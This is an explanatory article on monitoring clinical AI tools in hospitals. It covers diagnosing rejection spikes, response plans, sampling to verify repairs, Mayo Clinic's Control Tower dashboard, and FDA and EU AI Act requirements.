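Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 discharge summaries a week, and one week the rejection rate jumps from 12% to 24%. That Monday, the vendor updated the model, IT changed the screen so that doctors had to click "accept" or "reject" before closing a draft, and new residents started work.

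| Possible cause | What the log would show | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Experienced and new staff both reject more, wherever the new version runs | Run saved inputs through both versions and have experts label the results without knowing which is which |
| Screen change | Skips fall by about as much as rejections rise | Give a random half of users the old screen for a few days |
| New staff | Experienced staff still reject 12%, while the residents, who handle half of the summaries, reject 36% | Have experts label random summaries from both groups |

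The log can point to possible causes of a rise in rejections but can't confirm them. If rejections rise only among residents, they may be unfamiliar with the tool, or they may be noticing errors that their colleagues have learned to ignore. Expert labels distinguish these explanations. If the error rate is still 5% in the summaries both groups receive, the residents are rejecting more correct summaries. If it has risen to 10% for both groups, the experienced staff are missing the new errors.

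Comparing 100 random summaries from before the spike with 100 from after it would miss a doubling of the error rate more than half the time. Running the same inputs through both model versions is more efficient because it removes differences between patients, but the vendor must keep the old version available. The spike may also have more than one cause. The hospital could have avoided much of this investigation by delaying the model update until a few weeks after the residents arrived.

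### Deciding in advance how to respond

If nobody has agreed on a response beforehand, staff will argue about whether a problem is serious while the tool keeps running. El Arab and colleagues found that thresholds for action and corrective responses are poorly standardised, so each hospital has to choose its own. IHI describes organisations that make three people jointly responsible for each tool: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. With those roles, a plan might look like this, although the time limits are only illustrative:

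| Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | First step | If experts confirm a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error that could kill or permanently harm a patient | Clinical lead or senior clinician on call | 4 hours | Protect the affected patient, warn users and look for the same error elsewhere | Restrict the tool or switch it off |
| Error rate above a control limit or fixed maximum | All three owners | 2 working days | Warn users and label more random outputs | Roll back to the previous version or restrict use |
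| Unexplained shift in rejections, skips, automated flags or inputs | Data scientist | 5 working days | Review the affected outputs | Treat as a breach of the limit |

A single serious error needs a faster response than a breach of the limit because it may come from a fault that will recur. If a tool tells one patient to keep taking a blood thinner that doctors have put on hold, it may make the same mistake with the next patient whose drug is on hold. A control chart is unlikely to detect this, because a rare fault barely changes the overall error rate. The clinician on call should be able to switch the tool off without convening a committee, but turning it back on can wait for all three owners.

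Warning users is the quickest option but the weakest, because clinicians often miss errors even when they know errors are possible. A specific warning, such as "check whether blood thinners are on hold", gives them something to look for. Restricting use means turning the AI off for one task, such as drafting medication lists, or for one department. Rolling back restores an earlier version, whose known error rate still applies if its inputs haven't changed.

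Switching a tool off can also harm patients. The septic shock alert in the earlier example prevented 30 cases among 1,000 patients, and a hospital that switched it off after a false alarm on the chart would lose that benefit. Staff may be out of practice at working without the tool, so the plan should specify a fallback, such as having nurses return to a paper checklist.

### Verifying a repair

Staff should first run the input that caused the error through the repaired tool several times. They should then try similar cases, such as other drugs on hold, and rerun the hospital's labelled test cases to see whether the repair broke anything else. These checks cover only known cases, so they can't show that the overall error rate is back to normal.

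To confirm that a repair worked, the hospital should take a new random sample after the tool returns to use, and assume that the fault remains until the labels show otherwise. Suppose the error rate had doubled from 5% to 10%. If reviewers label 200 outputs and find at most 12 wrong, the hospital can reject an error rate of 10% or more at the 5% significance level. A tool that is back to 5% will pass this test about 80% of the time. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 33 hours, but a fall in rejections cannot replace them. After a successful repair, staff reset the CUSUM to zero.

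Retraining the model to repair it carries risks. El Arab and colleagues cite warnings about retraining on data that the tool has already influenced, as in the stem-cell transplant example. They also cite advice to decide in advance what should trigger retraining.

### Monitoring Control Tower at Mayo Clinic

Mayo Clinic's Control Tower model predicts which patients need palliative care (care aimed at relieving the symptoms and stress of serious illness). It runs on all inpatients at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, and makes about 80,000 predictions a day from 126 inputs. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, describes how the data science team monitored the model for two years.

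The team took six months to build a dashboard. Four members took turns being responsible for it for a month and checked it every Monday and Thursday. The Monday check caught problems from the weekend, and the Thursday check left time to fix anything before the next weekend. A check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong. The model's developer did not take a turn, because their job was to retrain the model when necessary.

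The dashboard compared the last two weeks of inputs and predictions with the data used to train the model. It once showed a gradual fall in recorded troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the laboratory had adopted a new code that was not linked to the model's input. The team then linked it. Faust and colleagues are cautious about models that retrain themselves. They give the example of a missing laboratory code, where such a model might learn a false pattern from the gap in the data.

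Most of the 14 incidents in the published log were more mundane, such as an expired server certificate or a database that was unavailable overnight. The log is a convenience sample, so it doesn't show how common each type of incident was. During the pandemic, Mayo put some IT staff on leave, and repairs that normally took a day took up to a week.

The team used four colours to show clinicians the tool's status. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a minor change to the layout. Yellow meant that performance might be worse, for example because the scores were a day old, and that clinicians should decide for themselves whether to use them. Red meant that clinicians should not use the tool until the team had fixed it. Deciding how large a shift counted as a problem was harder. One analyst might ignore a 5% shift in an input that another thought urgent, so the team discussed such cases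 by email.

The dashboard did not measure accuracy. The team had planned to collect data on which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority, so it could only infer declining performance from changes in the inputs and predictions. The average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day, which Faust and colleagues consider too small to matter in practice. If they mean percentage points, that is about 3.7 points over two years, which could be important for a model whose predictions are mostly close to zero. Without outcome data, the team could not tell whether patients had become sicker or the model had become less accurate.

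Mayo's routine checks take between 9 and 17 hours a year, while labelling 100 outputs a week at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours every week. A dashboard like Mayo's is well worth having because it takes so little time, but this may also be why hospitals are tempted to rely on it alone.

IHI reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews because no ready-made system yet tracks AI performance continuously. El Arab and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 39 sources on monitoring clinical AI, only nine of which described methods that anyone had tested or used in clinical practice. Only one described a method in clinical use for checking whether a tool works equally well for different groups of patients. Most of the other sources were opinion papers, simulations and narrative accounts. Smaller and rural hospitals, and those in poorer countries, may find continuous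 monitoring especially hard to sustain.

### Lighter monitoring for low-risk tools

A hospital that reviewed 100 outputs a week from each of twenty AI tools would need more than eight full-time reviewers. Those clinicians would do more good treating patients than checking whether a scheduling tool had suggested the best appointment. IHI recommends monitoring riskier tools more closely, with the most attention on those that influence the treatment of very sick patients.

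For a low-risk tool, automated checks for failures, a way for users to report problems and a small random audit may be enough, although they will detect deterioration more slowly. If reviewers label 100 outputs a quarter instead of 100 a week, an error rate that doubles from 5% to 10% will take about ten months on average to cross the same limit. That delay may be acceptable if the typical error is an awkward appointment time.

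A tool can become riskier without anyone reclassifying it. Clinicians may begin by using a chart summary to find old letters and later rely on it to decide whether a patient can safely take a drug. The hospital should therefore check each year what people use the tool for, and reconsider its risk level whenever the vendor adds a task. Even for low-risk tools, IHI's minimum is a fixed schedule, a list of measures to report, and thresholds that trigger a formal decision about whether to keep the tool.

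### What regulators and accreditors ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. It has so far set few specific requirements for monitoring AI. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked what triggers closer evaluation of an AI device, how organisations respond when performance declines, and how they balance expert review with automated monitoring. The FDA stated that the document was neither draft nor final guidance.

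In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper sets no current expectations, that comments are due by 19 October, and that manufacturers may need to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market in return for more monitoring afterwards. If it does, patients' safety will depend more on how well that monitoring works.

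In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including monitoring after deployment. MedTech Dive reported that the agency still planned, as of April 2026, to finalise it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the FDA, describing future changes to its AI and how it will test them. Final guidance from August 2025 gives nonbinding recommendations on what to put in such a plan (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). Once the FDA has approved a device with a plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective, so a hospital may receive a new version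 that the FDA has not separately reviewed. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to carry out the changes exactly as planned.

Some decision support software falls outside these rules. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* explains that US law does not treat software functions as devices if they meet certain criteria, one of which is that they do not analyse medical images. A hospital using such a tool can't rely on the FDA's device rules to require anyone to monitor it.

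The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals monitor the quality of AI tools after deployment.

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems, which include much medical AI, do not yet apply. Under Article 72, providers of these systems will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's life. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals, will have to monitor them according to the provider's instructions. If a hospital has reason to think a system poses a serious risk, it will have to suspend use and inform the provider.

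None of the FDA documents requires hospitals to draw a random sample or have clinicians label outputs, and neither of these two articles of the EU AI Act sets a sample size or requires expert review. A hospital that wants such checks has to require them itself. The checks depend on advance notice of every update, access to saved inputs and outputs, and the right to return to the previous version, all of which the hospital can secure in its contract with the vendor.
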